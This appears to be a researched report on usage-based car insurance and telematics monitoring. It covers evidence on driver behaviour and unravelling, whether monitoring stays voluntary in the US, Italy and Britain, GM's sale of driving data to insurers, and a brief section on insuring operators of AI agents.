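In *Welfare Implications of Proprietary Data Collection*, Reimers and Shiller (2018) studied fatal accidents, using the fact that five insurers launched monitoring in different states at different times. Each additional insurer offering monitoring was associated with 1.6% fewer vehicles in fatal accidents. To check whether better roads or policing explained this, they also looked at crashes by where each car was registered, since a car driven out of state keeps its insurance but is no longer affected by its home state's roads and policing. The association remained.

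The effect was strongest in the first few years after an insurer's launch. After more than three years, it was small and statistically insignificant. Reimers and Shiller conclude that drivers make an effort while they are monitored but do not form habits. That fits Jin and Vasserman's result, although the effect may also have faded because later recruits had less room to improve.

The size of the effect is much less clear. The average state had 2.88 monitoring programmes by 2014, which implies a 4.6% fall in vehicles involved in fatal accidents. Surveys suggested that 9% of drivers were enrolled, so Reimers and Shiller calculate that these drivers must have cut their risk by about half. But Jin and Vasserman cite an estimate that monitoring covered under 4% of the market that year. At that level, even if enrolled drivers had stopped having fatal accidents altogether, the fall would have been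 smaller than 4.6%, unless they had been unusually dangerous or each crash they avoided spared other cars too. Jin and Vasserman also dispute the launch dates in the published version, *The Impacts of Telematics on Competition and Consumer Behavior in Insurance* (2019). They say it dates the programme of the insurer they study up to four years too early, largely because the company ran trials first.

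A randomised experiment avoids most of these difficulties. *Re-examining Moral Hazard under Inattention* (Jin, 2023) describes one at a ride-hailing company that could detect from phone sensors when its drivers were holding their phones. The company sent a random subset of the worst offenders one text message pointing out the habit and mentioning that passenger complaints about unsafe driving could lead to suspension. Handheld phone use fell by a third on the first day and settled at 15% below its earlier level after a month. It also fell on trips to pick up passengers, when nobody was in the car to complain, so the reminder itself seems to have mattered.

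Financial exposure to accidents had no such effect. Drivers did not use their phones any less when regulatory changes in some states reduced their own insurance cover. Jin concludes that people take risks partly because they aren't thinking about them. *Can Telematics Improve Driving Style?* (2023) makes the related suggestion that the results of insurers' apps will depend on how policyholders engage with the feedback as well as on how they drive.

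The experiment is only limited evidence of a lasting effect, because the sensors kept running and the drivers had just learned that someone was watching. A change in behaviour can also have a much smaller effect on accidents. Jin estimates that 1% less phone use per mile means 0.06% fewer accidents, so a 15% cut would prevent just under 1% of them.

Jin also questions whether insurance claims are a good measure of accidents, since people do not report every crash. In their earlier work, Jin and Vasserman tried to limit this problem by counting only liability claims, where another party has a reason to report the accident, but Jin now doubts that this is enough.

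A few months of data are enough to sort drivers, but if their improvement fades when monitoring stops, keeping them careful requires continued monitoring. In Reimers and Shiller's theoretical model, the insurer's choice depends on two amounts. Let *r* be the money that would compensate a good driver for the effort of driving carefully for a period, and *A* the accident costs that this care prevents. If *r* is less than *A*, the insurer earns more by monitoring permanently. If *r* is greater than *A*, it earns more by monitoring once to identify the good drivers and then stopping. Early American programmes usually did stop, some after as little as 30 days, which in this model is what an insurer does when it mainly wants to sort drivers.

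### What happened to people who refused

Prices did not rise for drivers who refused monitoring. The insurer that Jin and Vasserman studied kept its ordinary prices the same when it introduced monitoring, and they confirmed that enrolled and unenrolled customers faced identical prices before monitoring discounts. The insurer in Soleymanian and colleagues' study also quoted everyone an ordinary price and offered monitoring as a discount from it. Finder (2019), in *Study analyzes benefits of tracking devices for auto insurance*, reported that premiums across the country rose nearly 25% in seven years, to $1,470. But that figure does not separate monitored from unmonitored drivers, so it is not evidence of a penalty for refusing.

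The only estimate of such a penalty comes from a simulation by Jin and Vasserman. If regulators had not constrained the insurer and rivals had kept their prices fixed, it would have earned the most by adding a 2.7% surcharge for people who refused monitoring, about $10 on the average six-month liability premium of $380, and giving people who enrolled a 22.1% discount. For the first six months, a driver who refused would have paid about 32% more than an identical driver who enrolled, nearly all of it because of the discount.

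Unravelling hardly starts here because the volunteers were few and only moderately safer than everyone else. If 15% of customers enrol and their underlying risk is 21% lower than the others', roughly as in Jin and Vasserman's model, removing them raises the pool's average cost by about 3%. In the five-operator example, the first departure raised the premium by 17% because the operator that left had only a third of the average risk.

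Jin and Vasserman give two reasons for the missing surcharge. Some state regulators dislike any price increase, and a surcharge would have been unprofitable because many customers would have switched insurers rather than accept a device. In their 2021 abstract, they attribute the absence of unravelling to dislike of monitoring and other obstacles. In a reworded abstract, they keep the 30% figure but no longer mention unravelling.

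The second reason depends on drivers being able to switch to an insurer that doesn't monitor. Until the second half of 2016, no rival offered monitoring in the three states modelled in the study, so a driver who resented a surcharge could easily find such an insurer. The study cannot show what drivers who refuse monitoring would pay if every large insurer monitored and could guess why a new customer had left their previous insurer.

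### Who gained

Jin and Vasserman compared the market they observed with a simulated one that had no monitoring. Averaged over all drivers, including the great majority who never enrolled, drivers gained $11.60 a year from monitoring, the insurer gained $7.90, and its rivals lost $6.20. The insurer's profit rose by 23.6%. The total gain was $13.30 per driver, or 1.7% of premiums, after allowing $35 per monitored customer for running the programme.

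Most of this gain came from better driving. When Jin and Vasserman removed the change in behaviour from the model, the total gain fell to $4.80. Sorting can help society by letting safe drivers buy cover that had been too expensive for them, but everyone in these states already had to buy liability insurance, and the average amount of cover rose by only 0.28%.

Insurers also kept much of what they learned to themselves. In a 2014 filing that Reimers and Shiller examined, the safest drivers monitored by Progressive, a large American insurer, had claims equal to 30.7% of their premiums, compared with an industry average of 63.6%. These drivers got the largest discounts but were still the company's most profitable monitored customers, because no rival knew how safe they were.

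The estimate of $11.60 for drivers may be too favourable to monitoring because Jin and Vasserman held rivals' prices fixed. Chen and Jiang (2019), in *Effects of Monitoring Technology on the Insurance Market*, modelled two insurers that both adjust their prices, and found that drivers can lose. If only one insurer monitors, it targets safe drivers and leaves risky ones to its competitor. The two then compete less directly, so both can charge more. The competitor may prefer not to monitor even if the technology is free, because monitoring too would intensify price competition. This result is theoretical, and Jiang told Finder that they did not have the data to see what had happened to prices.

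Reimers and Shiller's evidence suggests that any such arrangement was unstable. The first insurer to offer monitoring in a state raised its profits by about 14%, but that gain fell to less than 1% once three or four rivals had programmes. Later entrants made no significant gain. Competitors evidently did copy Progressive, at least after a 2011 change in patent law made its patents easier to overturn.

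The $13.30 is probably too low if we include people outside the insurance contract, because it counts only the claims that insurers pay, and many accident victims never recover their full losses. Jin notes that American car insurers paid $196 billion in claims in 2011, while accidents cost more than $1 trillion in total. If monitoring prevents crashes, it also prevents some of this uninsured harm.

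Some scholars think this settles the matter. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Researcher from University of Chicago Provides Details of New Studies and Findings*, a 2023 article in the *Journal of Legal Analysis* concluded that the social benefits of tracking "dramatically outweigh" its costs to privacy, and criticised states such as California for restricting it. The argument depends heavily on how many lives tracking saves, and the evidence for a large effect on fatal accidents is shaky. There is a stronger case that tracking has some social benefit than for any particular estimate of its size.

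### If rivals could see the scores

An insurer that gives drivers an upfront discount to enrol in monitoring learns which of them are safe. It recovers the money later by charging the safe drivers slightly less than its uninformed rivals would. If the law made the insurer share its monitoring scores, rivals could offer those drivers a better deal without paying for the information.

Jin and Vasserman simulated such a rule. The money amounts are per driver per year:

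| | Actual pricing | Most profitable pricing | Scores shared with rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discount for enrolling | 4.6% | 22.1% | 8.3% |
| Surcharge for refusing | 0% | 2.7% | 1.6% |
| Share of market monitored | 3.0% | 4.4% | 3.4% |
| Drivers' gain over actual pricing | – | $4.70 | $2.20 |
| Insurer's profit | $46.50 | $61.20 | $49.30 |
| Rivals' profit | $149.20 | $138.20 | $147.10 |
| Total gain over actual pricing | – | $8.40 | $2.90 |

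With shared scores, rivals would pass on 81% more of the value of a good score to drivers than the insurer actually did. The insurer would have to become more generous at renewal too, and would save money by cutting the discount for enrolling. Fewer people would then accept monitoring. (The surcharge is 1.6% in the paper's table but 0.8% in its text.)

Jin and Vasserman conclude that compulsory sharing would hurt consumers. That is true compared with the most profitable pricing, which the insurer never adopted. Compared with the prices it charged, drivers in the simulation gain $2.20 a year from sharing. The result is therefore a reason to worry that sharing weakens the incentive to collect data, but poor evidence that drivers would be worse off than they were. Jin and Vasserman suggest a compromise similar to a patent, in which an insurer would keep the scores to itself for a short time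 and then have to share them.

The simulation leaves out rivals' own monitoring programmes. Where those exist, sharing would also spare drivers who change insurer from being monitored again to prove the same thing.

### What could carry over to AI agents

The operator of an AI agent has more ways to respond to monitoring than a driver. It can lower the agent's spending cap, require a person to approve large purchases, switch to a more reliable model or stop offering a risky task. Monitoring could therefore well change how operators behave, but the size of that effect is unknown, and the 30% found among volunteer drivers is not even a rough estimate of it.

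Some of these changes might outlast the monitoring. A €400 spending cap stays in place until somebody raises it, whereas a driver has to resist picking up the phone on every trip. Human review, like careful driving, takes effort every day, and an operator may cut back on it as soon as the insurer stops monitoring.

Reimers and Shiller's model suggests that permanent monitoring is more profitable for insurers when caution is a small burden compared with the losses it prevents, as it often is for an operator. A software company that accepts monitoring of its booking agent should therefore not assume that the monitoring will end after six months, as it did for most of these drivers.

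Operators would also make the easiest changes first, as the drivers did when they braked more gently but drove just as far. If an insurer scores an agent by how many of its actions a human reviewer rejects, the operator can most easily improve the score by sending the reviewer fewer actions.

Sorting may work less well than it does for cars, because operators can easily replace their agents. A useful score would probably have to measure how carefully the operator tests and supervises its agents, which is likely to change more slowly.

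Insurers will also struggle to measure either effect from claims alone. Jin and Vasserman's main estimate drew on about 755,000 drivers in each period, because six months of claims reveal very little about someone who files one a decade. An insurer with a few hundred operators would have to count errors and near misses instead, but the phone experiment shows that a large change in a risky habit may have little effect on losses. The cleanest test would be to offer monitoring to a random half of new operators, compare the losses of everyone offered it with those of everyone else, and keep comparing them after the monitoring stops.

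## Has car monitoring stayed voluntary?

Car monitoring has stayed voluntary for most drivers in the United States and Italy. Italian insurers have used dedicated tracking devices since 2011, and American programmes are older, but about four in five drivers in each country have insurance without tracking. But in the southern Italian province of Caserta, almost 60% of car policies come with a device. In the United Kingdom, insurers aim tracking mainly at young drivers, who may have much less choice than their parents.

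### How many Americans take part

Insurers use the term "usage-based insurance" for policies priced with telematics. The market research company J.D. Power (2022) found that 16% of American car insurance customers had such a policy, twice the share in 2016. By June 2026, 20% of customers and 30% of recent shoppers had one, according to PropertyCasualty360's *JD Power digital tools boosting auto insurance shopping* (2026).

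The growth since 2022 may be smaller than it looks. The newer study surveyed 12,437 people who had recently asked at least one rival insurer for a quote, according to J.D. Power's *Digital Becomes the New Front Door for Auto Insurance Shopping* (2026). People looking for a lower price are probably more willing to accept monitoring than people who renew without shopping around.

It is harder to tell how many drivers had the option. Insurance Journal's *Customers’ Search for Better Auto Rates Has UBI Heating Up* (2026) reported that just 17% of insurers offered shoppers a programme, but that counts companies, and a few companies have most of the customers. In Actuarial Review's *Bumps in the Telematics Road* (2024), the telematics advocate Matteo Carbone gave much higher figures for new customers who buy directly from the largest insurers. Fewer customers who buy through an agent take part.

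| What the figure counts | Share | Year |
|---|---|---|
| Insurers that offer shoppers a programme | 17% | 2026 |
| New direct customers in a programme, at six of the ten largest insurers | 46–70% | 2024 |
| Recent shoppers who enrolled | 30% | 2026 |
| Customers in a programme, among people who had sought a rival quote | 20% | 2026 |
| Customers in a programme | 16% | 2022 |

Carbone also said that most insurers offer telematics pricing only to new customers, so low participation may partly reflect a lack of offers rather than refusals. According to Insurance Journal, 57% of customers shopped for car insurance in 2025 and about 30% of those switched, so roughly 17% of all customers changed insurer that year. If only those customers received an offer, about five in six did not receive one. Even if 30% of the switchers enrolled, only about 5% of all customers would join a programme in a year.

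### From rewards to penalties

Early American programmes promised that monitoring could only lower a driver's premium. Actuarial Review reports that drivers now get penalised too. Not every programme does this. In 2024 the article's author joined one run by the insurer Safeco, which tracked her through a phone app for 90 days. It gave her one discount for signing up and another for a good score, and would not have charged her more for a bad one.

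The insurer in Jin and Vasserman's study could already impose surcharges but rarely did. An insurer's price filings with state regulators can therefore overstate how often drivers pay more, because they may permit surcharges that the insurer seldom applies. This makes it hard to tell how far the shift has gone.

A surcharge for a bad score, unlike a surcharge for refusing to be monitored, may at first reduce participation. Suppose a driver thinks she has an even chance of saving $200 a year or saving nothing. Her expected gain is $100, slightly more than the $93 that the average driver in Jin and Vasserman's study wanted before accepting monitoring, so she enrols. If a bad score would cost her $100, her expected gain falls to $50 and she stays out.

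Over a longer period, surcharges could make refusal more expensive. Drivers with bad scores would have a reason to move to unmonitored cover, which would raise the average cost of insuring the people there. Carbone predicted in 2024 that within five or ten years all insurers would require telematics and treat anyone without the app as a "nonstandard risk", the industry's term for a driver whom ordinary insurers would rather avoid. But he has spent years promoting the technology, and participation, at about 20%, is still far from universal.

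Insurers can also spread monitoring without changing anyone's price. Since 2023 Progressive has been adding continuous telematics features, such as crash detection, to its app for a larger share of its customers. A driver may switch one on because she wants help after an accident. (Carmakers have also sold data from drivers who did not realise that they had agreed to share it, and enrolment figures miss those drivers.)

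By the four-part test, car monitoring in the United States is still voluntary. People who refuse it miss a discount, but there is little evidence that they generally pay more than they would if monitoring did not exist. They can easily shop around, since shoppers now get 3.5 quotes on average, the most since J.D. Power's study began. Most customers are outside the programmes, either because they refused or because they were never asked.

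### Italy's discount law

Italy's 2017 competition act, *Legge annuale per il mercato e la concorrenza* (published in the Gazzetta Ufficiale), requires insurers to give a "significant" discount to drivers who accept a black box, a device that records the car's activity. Drivers can also get a discount by letting the insurer inspect the car, or by having a lock that stops the engine from starting if they have drunk too much. The insurer pays to install, run and remove the box, and must show each customer the discount in euros and as a percentage.

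The insurance regulator, IVASS (2018), then specified that the discount should match the fall in the "pure premium", which is the frequency of claims multiplied by their average cost, over three years of policies with boxes. Suppose drivers without a box make six claims per 100 cars and similar drivers with a box make five, at an average cost of €4,000. The pure premium falls from €240 to €200, so the discount should be about 17%. It would be the same whether the box had made drivers more careful or had attracted drivers who were already careful. The formula resembles the pricing that drives unravelling in the five-operator example, because people with boxes pay according to the risk of their own group.

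An additional discount was meant for good drivers in places with many claims and high premiums. To qualify, they needed a box and four years without an accident that was at least half their fault. Parliament wanted to narrow the regional differences in what equally safe drivers pay.

However, the black-box discount depended on a ministerial decree, due within 90 days, that would define the devices. In July 2018, *Ancora niente risparmio per l’adozione delle scatole nere sull’auto* (Tajè, 2018) reported that the discounts were still not compulsory because the government had not issued the decrees. In 2024, Riccardo Cesari of IVASS told parliament in *Memoria dell’IVASS in relazione agli artt. 19 e 20 del DDL concorrenza* (Cesari, 2024) that they were still missing. Italy's competition authority, AGCM (2026), was still waiting for implementing rules in June 2026.

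The 2017 law therefore explains little of the spread of black boxes in Italy. IVASS found that they had already spread quickly between 2014 and 2016. Cesari attributes their popularity partly to "welcome" discounts that insurers chose to offer new customers. After the law passed, there was no lasting rise in the years for which IVASS figures are to hand:

- 20.8% of policies in the second quarter of 2021, according to Italia Informa;
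- 21.2% in early 2022, according to Business24's *Assicurazioni rc auto media a 353 euro* (2022);
- 18% at the end of 2023, in figures published by Italy's Senato, the upper house of parliament;
- 17.8% at the end of 2024, according to IVASS (2025);
- 17.7% at the end of 2025, according to Musto (2026), in *Rca, rallenta l’aumento*.

### High premiums and fraud

Italy's national figure no longer looks high compared with the American one, although the Italian figure counts policies and the American one counts survey respondents. The figures are still high in southern Italy, where Musto reports that 59.5% of policies in Caserta and 48.1% in Naples had a monitoring box at the end of 2025. Between 2014 and 2016, IVASS found very few boxes in the north-east.

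High premiums are one likely reason, since a percentage discount saves more on an expensive policy. The average policy costs €252 more in Naples than in Aosta, the cheapest province, so a 20% discount would save a driver in Naples about €50 more a year. Italia Informa reports that boxes are most common in provinces with above-average prices.

But high premiums do not explain the national trend. Between early 2022 and the end of 2025, the average price of compulsory cover rose 22%, from €353 to €432, while the share of policies with boxes fell by 3.5 percentage points. A percentage discount saves more money when prices are higher, so if drivers responded only to its value, more of them should have accepted a box. Perhaps insurers cut their welcome discounts over the same period, but we can't tell from average prices whether they did.

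Insurers have a reason to want boxes for fighting fraud, even when the boxes reveal nothing about how someone drives. Under the 2017 law, the record from a compliant box is full proof in a civil case unless the other side shows that the device failed or someone tampered with it. Insurers can use that record to contest a staged accident, as can honest drivers to answer a false accusation.

IVASS reports that insurers saved €216 million in 2024 by stopping motor fraud, about 1.7% of the roughly €13 billion that drivers paid for compulsory cover. The savings figure is a poor measure of what the boxes contribute, because it includes fraud caught by any method and leaves out fraud that the boxes deterred.

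Franco Urlini, a manager at the insurer Generali, argues in Insurance Europe's *A new generation* (2022) that the benefits are clear because cars with devices have fewer claims, especially among young drivers, and less fraud. He thinks there are fewer claims because people drive more carefully when monitored. But careful and honest drivers may also be more willing to accept a device, and his comparison does not separate the two explanations. Fraud and high premiums are just as hard to separate as causes of southern take-up, because fraud raises the cost of claims and therefore premiums.

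### Is a box effectively mandatory in Caserta?

Car monitoring probably hasn't become compulsory in Caserta. About 40% of policies there have no monitoring box, and in Naples more than half have none. Italian insurers must also accept any driver who applies on their published terms, so they can't turn away someone who refuses a device. But an insurer could in principle sell unmonitored cover at a price that few people in Caserta would pay.

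The missing measurement is the price gap between similar drivers with and without a box, which is hard to find because Italian insurers discount so widely. Musto reports that 91.3% of policies carry some discount, worth €226 on average, or 40% of the list price. A driver who refuses a box may lose one discount and negotiate another. AGCM is concerned that discounts on this scale make reference prices uninformative. Such discounts also make it hard for a driver to know how much refusing a box costs her.

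Leaving a monitored policy may be harder than refusing one. Cesari cites an IVASS estimate that drivers with a box are about 60% less likely to change insurer when their policy ends, other things being equal. Rival insurers generally can't obtain or read their driving records. Some insurers reduced premiums from the second year only for customers who stayed, charged to remove the box, or imposed penalties when customers returned it. IVASS's analysis of about four million contracts suggested that this loyalty made it easier for insurers to raise prices the longer a customer stayed.

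A driver can therefore join freely and a year later have a strong reason to stay. The four-part test would miss this if it were applied only to new customers, so it should also cover what drivers would lose by leaving.

The bill that Cesari discussed would forbid insurers to charge for removing a box when the annual contract ends. It would also let drivers take a year of mileage data to a new insurer, which would pay up to €20 for it. Parliament passed a law with measures on black boxes in December 2024, but AGCM thinks obstacles to switching may remain. AGCM and IVASS opened a joint inquiry in June 2026 and are due to finish it by the end of 2027.

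The government also wants to reform compulsory car insurance more broadly. Il Sole 24 Ore's *Car insurance, average price at €423* (2026) reports on a bill that aims to reward safe driving and make premiums depend less on a driver's address. If insurers couldn't rely as much on addresses, they would have more reason to ask for driving data.

### Young drivers in Britain

Drivers in the United Kingdom also have to be insured, and insurers there sell black-box policies mainly to young and newly qualified drivers. These drivers face some of the highest premiums and have little driving history, so a few months of data can change an insurer's view of an 18-year-old much more than its view of someone with 30 years of claim-free driving. If pricing alone can make monitoring compulsory for a group, young drivers are a likely candidate.

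The best way to test whether car monitoring has stayed voluntary is to compare quotes with and without a device for the same driver, car, address and level of cover. Suppose an 18-year-old's cheapest quote is £1,400 with a device and £1,750 without. Paying 25% more to avoid the device is unpleasant but leaves her a choice. If the quote without it were £3,500, she could still lawfully refuse the device, but few people her age could afford to.

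Whether young drivers have an alternative to a black-box policy depends on the price of the next-cheapest quote. Evidence that black-box policies are usually the cheapest would show only that young drivers have a reason to choose one. Participation figures wouldn't settle the question either, because a young driver who can't afford a policy with or without a black box may give up driving or become a named driver on a parent's policy. A count of young people's own policies wouldn't record either choice as a refusal.

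It is plausible that teenagers in Britain are effectively compelled to accept car monitoring, but this is unproven without matched insurance quotes. Conclusions about the whole country need the same caution, because teenagers could have very little choice even if few older drivers participate.

### Why most drivers still stay out

Privacy concerns are the most common explanation for low take-up. *Driven by digital innovations* (Van den Boom, 2021), a doctoral thesis on telematics in the European Union, cites research showing that consumers mostly worry about privacy, while insurers face technical, economic and legal obstacles. Michael DeLong of the Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group, told *Actuarial Review* that the amount of data collected and the lack of transparency put people off.

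Carbone disagrees, arguing that many people have never been offered tracking. The high participation among new direct customers supports him, at least for the United States. But DeLong could still be right, because people who dislike tracking may avoid the insurers that promote it most heavily.

Regional differences in Italy suggest that many people would drop their objections for a large enough saving. Drivers in Caserta and the north-east live under the same national law, but a much larger share of drivers in Caserta accept a box. They might care less about privacy, but more likely they stand to save more. For most drivers elsewhere, the saving may be too small to justify the intrusion and the bother. The Actuarial Review writer, for example, had to keep correcting the app about who was driving, and it sometimes recorded her husband as driving when he was on a plane.

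The evidence that people stay out because they fear surcharges is weaker. The example of the driver with an even chance of a good score shows how that fear could keep people out, but most of the Americans in Soleymanian and colleagues' study also declined the programme, even though the insurer never imposed a surcharge. Fear may still matter if people do not believe an insurer's promise not to impose surcharges. DeLong suspects that companies use the data to raise premiums in various ways.

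Competition from insurance without monitoring probably matters more, because customers who face a surcharge for refusing monitoring can switch to a rival insurer, as Jin and Vasserman found. That protection would weaken if, as Carbone predicts, the large insurers all began to treat a missing driving record as a bad sign.

Regulation has partly protected drivers' ability to refuse monitoring. Some American regulators resist price increases, which makes it harder for insurers to charge drivers more for refusing. Italy requires insurers to accept every driver, which keeps unmonitored cover on sale. But the missing Italian decrees also left drivers without an easy way to move their data, which helped insurers keep the customers who had accepted a monitoring box.

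The best explanation for why unravelling has stalled is that monitoring saves drivers little and insurers still sell ordinary cover. This suggests that unravelling is more likely to resume among drivers who pay high premiums, have little other evidence that they are safe, and can find few insurers willing to cover them without monitoring.

Among operators of AI agents, that description fits a month-old company whose agents move money. It has no claims history, and one error could be expensive. An established firm whose agents only compare prices could probably refuse monitoring for years. It would therefore be hard to tell from a 20% acceptance rate across all operators whether the new company had a choice. To find out, an insurer or regulator would have to compare what similar new companies pay with and without monitoring, and count those that never launched because they could not get cover.

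## Where did drivers' data go?

Insurers could see how some General Motors (GM) customers drove, even if those customers had turned down a monitoring discount. GM recorded their driving through a feature called OnStar Smart Driver and sold the records to two data companies, which turned them into reports for insurers. According to the regulators who took action against GM, many of these customers learned about the reports only when an insurer refused to cover them or raised their premium.

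### What GM collected and who bought it

OnStar is a subscription service that connects GM's cars to emergency help, navigation and diagnostics. GM added Smart Driver in 2016 and presented it as a game in which drivers earned badges and kept up "streaks" of good driving.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces American consumer protection law. According to its *Complaint* against GM, two separate programs gathered data from the cars. One ran in cars enrolled in Smart Driver and recorded events such as hard braking, hard acceleration, speeds above 80 mph and unfastened seat belts, along with the time, the place and the car's identification number. It sent all of this to GM when the driver switched off the engine.

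The other program sent GM the car's position every three seconds. GM created the program for internal purposes, but by 2018 its own privacy assessments listed "data monetization" as the main purpose. GM later expanded the program from about 500,000 cars to about nine million because a contract with a buyer required the expansion.

| Buyer | Contract began | What GM supplied | What the buyer did with it |
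|---|---|---|---|
| Verisk | 2016 | Name, address, car's identification number, mileage, hard braking and acceleration, speeds above 80 mph | Compiled reports for insurers |
| LexisNexis | 2019 | Name, address, email, car's identification number, driving events, seat belt use, location | Compiled reports for insurers |
| Wejo, then Jacobs | 2018 | Position every three seconds, driving events, and at one point the radio station | Licensed the data to planners, advertisers and retailers |

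Accounts differ on whether Verisk also received drivers' locations. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026) alleges that Verisk's contract barred GM from sending them. Drivers suing in a federal class action allege that Verisk received them anyway. The contract is good evidence of what the companies intended, but it doesn't prove what GM sent.

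### One button for two questions

GM signed drivers up at the dealership, using three screens. On the first, GM asked them to accept OnStar's terms. Anyone who tried to decline saw a warning that GM would deactivate all services, including the automatic response to a crash. The second screen had a single button to accept both Smart Driver and alerts about things like tyre pressure and oil changes. The third summarised the driver's choices but listed only the alerts.

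The FTC alleges that GM never told drivers on these screens that it would sell their data. GM mentioned insurers in its privacy statement, but only as companies that a driver might authorise to request data.

The plaintiffs in the class action allege that GM rewarded dealers who activated OnStar and penalised those who did not, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of Georgia's *Opinion and Order* (2026). Some dealership staff allegedly clicked through the screens without asking the customer.

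People who opted out could still have their data collected. Actuarial Review describes a couple who had refused data collection in GM's phone app. GM collected their data anyway because the website had a separate setting that did not match the app's.

### From a hard brake to a higher premium

Verisk and LexisNexis are consumer reporting agencies, which compile reports on individuals as credit bureaus do. They used each car's identification number to match driving events to a person. A report typically covered six months, and LexisNexis reports listed every event with its date and time. One driver interviewed by the Atlanta television station WSB-TV found that GM had shared 603 entries about her.

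Insurers paid for access to these databases and could look up people who asked for a quote or renewed a policy. The class action's plaintiffs allege that each database had five of the ten largest insurers as customers. Nobody has published a count of the drivers who paid more because of this data. They may be a small share of the market, since Actuarial Review notes that relatively few American cars were in such programmes.

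Drivers found out through adverse action notices, which insurers send when something in a consumer report leads them to refuse cover or charge more. According to the FTC, some of these notices cited the driving data as the reason for cancelled policies and higher premiums.

The insurer in the five-operator example had to guess what silent customers were hiding, but GM's data let insurers buy that information. A driver could refuse every discount programme and still get a price based on months of monitoring. The four-part test would miss her, as enrolment figures would, because it assumes that people know when they are taking part.

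Monitoring also loses much of its benefit when drivers don't know about it. In Jin and Vasserman's model, most of the benefit came from better driving, and a driver who doesn't know that an insurer is watching won't brake more gently because of it. Smart Driver's badges may have improved some people's driving, but they can't have done much for customers who had never heard of the feature.

California drivers escaped the higher premiums. GM sold their data too, but state law forbids insurers from using it to set prices, and investigators found that insurers had ordered no reports on Californians. Peppet's option of barring insurers from using information therefore seems to have worked here, even though the consent screens had failed. It did not prevent the loss of privacy, because LexisNexis still received data on where Californians parked.

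### What regulators and courts have decided

GM announced that it stopped sharing data with Verisk and LexisNexis in March 2024, days after the *New York Times* reported the practice, and it closed Smart Driver that June. The announcement confirms that GM had shared the data. The legal dispute is mainly about what drivers had agreed to, and courts have not ruled on that in most of the cases.

The FTC settled its case and made the settlement final in January 2026. Under the FTC's *Decision and Order*, GM neither admits nor denies the allegations. The document's formal findings cover little more than the companies' identities and the FTC's jurisdiction.

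The order bans GM from giving driving or location data to consumer reporting agencies for five years. After that, GM may resume if drivers clearly agree. For the order's full 20 years, GM needs drivers' consent before it collects, uses or shares such data, with exceptions for purposes such as emergencies. GM must get separate consent for each unrelated feature, so it can no longer ask drivers to accept Smart Driver and oil-change alerts together. It also may not make a product worse because someone refuses, unless the product needs the data to work. GM told The Record, in *FTC proposes 5-year ban on GM selling sensitive driver info*, that the settlement went beyond existing law and included steps it had already taken.

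GM also settled California's case, agreeing to pay $12.75 million, according to the Los Angeles County District Attorney's *General Motors to Pay $12.75M to Settle California Consumer Protection Lawsuit* (2026). That is nearly two thirds of the roughly $20 million that prosecutors say GM earned nationwide from LexisNexis and Verisk. The California Attorney General's *Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction* makes the terms binding.

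In April 2026 the judge let most of the federal class action go ahead, including wiretapping claims against GM and credit-reporting claims against the two data companies, according to Bloomberg Law's *GM, Analytics Firms Fail to Shake Lawsuit Over Drivers’ Data* (2026). The case is still at an early stage, when a judge has to assume that the plaintiffs' allegations are true, so the ruling doesn't establish that they are.

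Texas sued GM separately in 2024, alleging that the company had buried its disclosures in 50 pages of text. Howard's *GM warns of unlimited litigation threat for selling private customer data* describes the claim as pending and puts it at $18 billion or more. That figure is the maximum penalty of $10,000 multiplied by 1.8 million Texans, so it is a poor guide to what a court might award.

### The phone apps

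Texas brought another case in January 2025, against the insurer Allstate and its data subsidiary Arity. It concerns phones, so it could affect people whose cars collect no data. According to WilmerHale's *Texas AG Brings First Ever Lawsuit Under a State Comprehensive Privacy Law* (2025), Texas alleges that Allstate designed code that other companies could build into their apps, and that anyone who downloaded one of those apps unknowingly downloaded Allstate's software too.

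Arity's partners have included the apps Life360, GasBuddy and MyRadar, according to Actuarial Review. Someone who installed one of them to find cheap petrol or check the weather could end up with a driving score. Texas alleges that Arity paid developers to include its code and that Allstate gathered data on more than 45 million people. InsuranceNewsNet's *Texas AG Ken Paxton sues Allstate over collection of driver data* quotes the company as saying that consumers consent in a "simple and transparent way". Consumers are supposed to consent twice, in the app and again when they ask for a quote, but some told reporters that they had understood neither request.

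The court dispute has mostly been about whether Allstate and its subsidiary Arity 875 can be sued in Texas. A judge dismissed both companies because neither is based in the state, according to MLex's *Texas court lacks jurisdiction over Allstate, subsidiary, judge says* (2025). The law firm Daniel Stark says instead that Allstate remains a defendant and only Arity contests jurisdiction. In the latest reported step, appeal judges heard Arity's case in May 2026 and seemed divided, according to Bloomberg Law's *Allstate Defense to Paxton App Tracking Suit Splits Texas Court* (2026). The courts have not yet decided whether the drivers gave valid consent.

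### What a record of journeys gives away

GM's location data was detailed enough to show one car circling a hospital's parking garage. A month of data from another car exposed the driver's routine between home and work. California's prosecutors add that parking records could reveal visits to clinics, houses of worship and protests.

GM's contracts called for coordinates recorded with up to six decimal places, a resolution the FTC equates to about 4.5 inches. Ordinary satellite navigation is usually accurate only to within a few metres, but that is still enough to identify a building.

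Removing names from such data does little to hide people. In a 2020 court filing, an industry group that includes GM warned that four random points in time and space could identify a person with 95% accuracy. The same figure appears in *Unique in the Crowd* (2013), by Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues, who studied 15 months of records from 1.5 million mobile phone users. The records showed the hour and the nearest phone mast whenever someone made or received a call or text. For 95% of people, four points picked at random from their record were enough to single them out, because no one else's record contained all four.

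To identify the owner of a record they had singled out, a snoop would still need to learn a few of the person's movements from another source, such as dated photographs or card payments. This is often easier with cars, because a car parked in the same driveway every night can be traced to an address. Under the FTC's order, data therefore does not count as anonymous if it can be linked to the place where the owner keeps the car.

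The order doesn't restrict approximate location data, which places a car only within an area at least 1,850 feet in radius (about one square kilometre). Phone masts often cover areas of a similar size, so a long series of these approximate locations could probably still single out many drivers.

### New uses for old data

Function creep is the use of data or a system beyond its original purpose. For example, GM built its position data program for internal purposes, but the data was later used for outdoor advertising and for choosing shop sites. GM approved each company that licensed the data through Wejo but did not tell drivers who those companies were. When Wejo went bankrupt, the consulting company Jacobs bought its assets and signed its own agreement with GM on the same day.

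Driving data can also be used as evidence, as black-box records are in Italian accident disputes. The FTC's order lets GM use driving data without consent to defend itself against product liability and warranty claims. If a driver sues GM over faulty brakes, the company could therefore use records of her braking in its defense.

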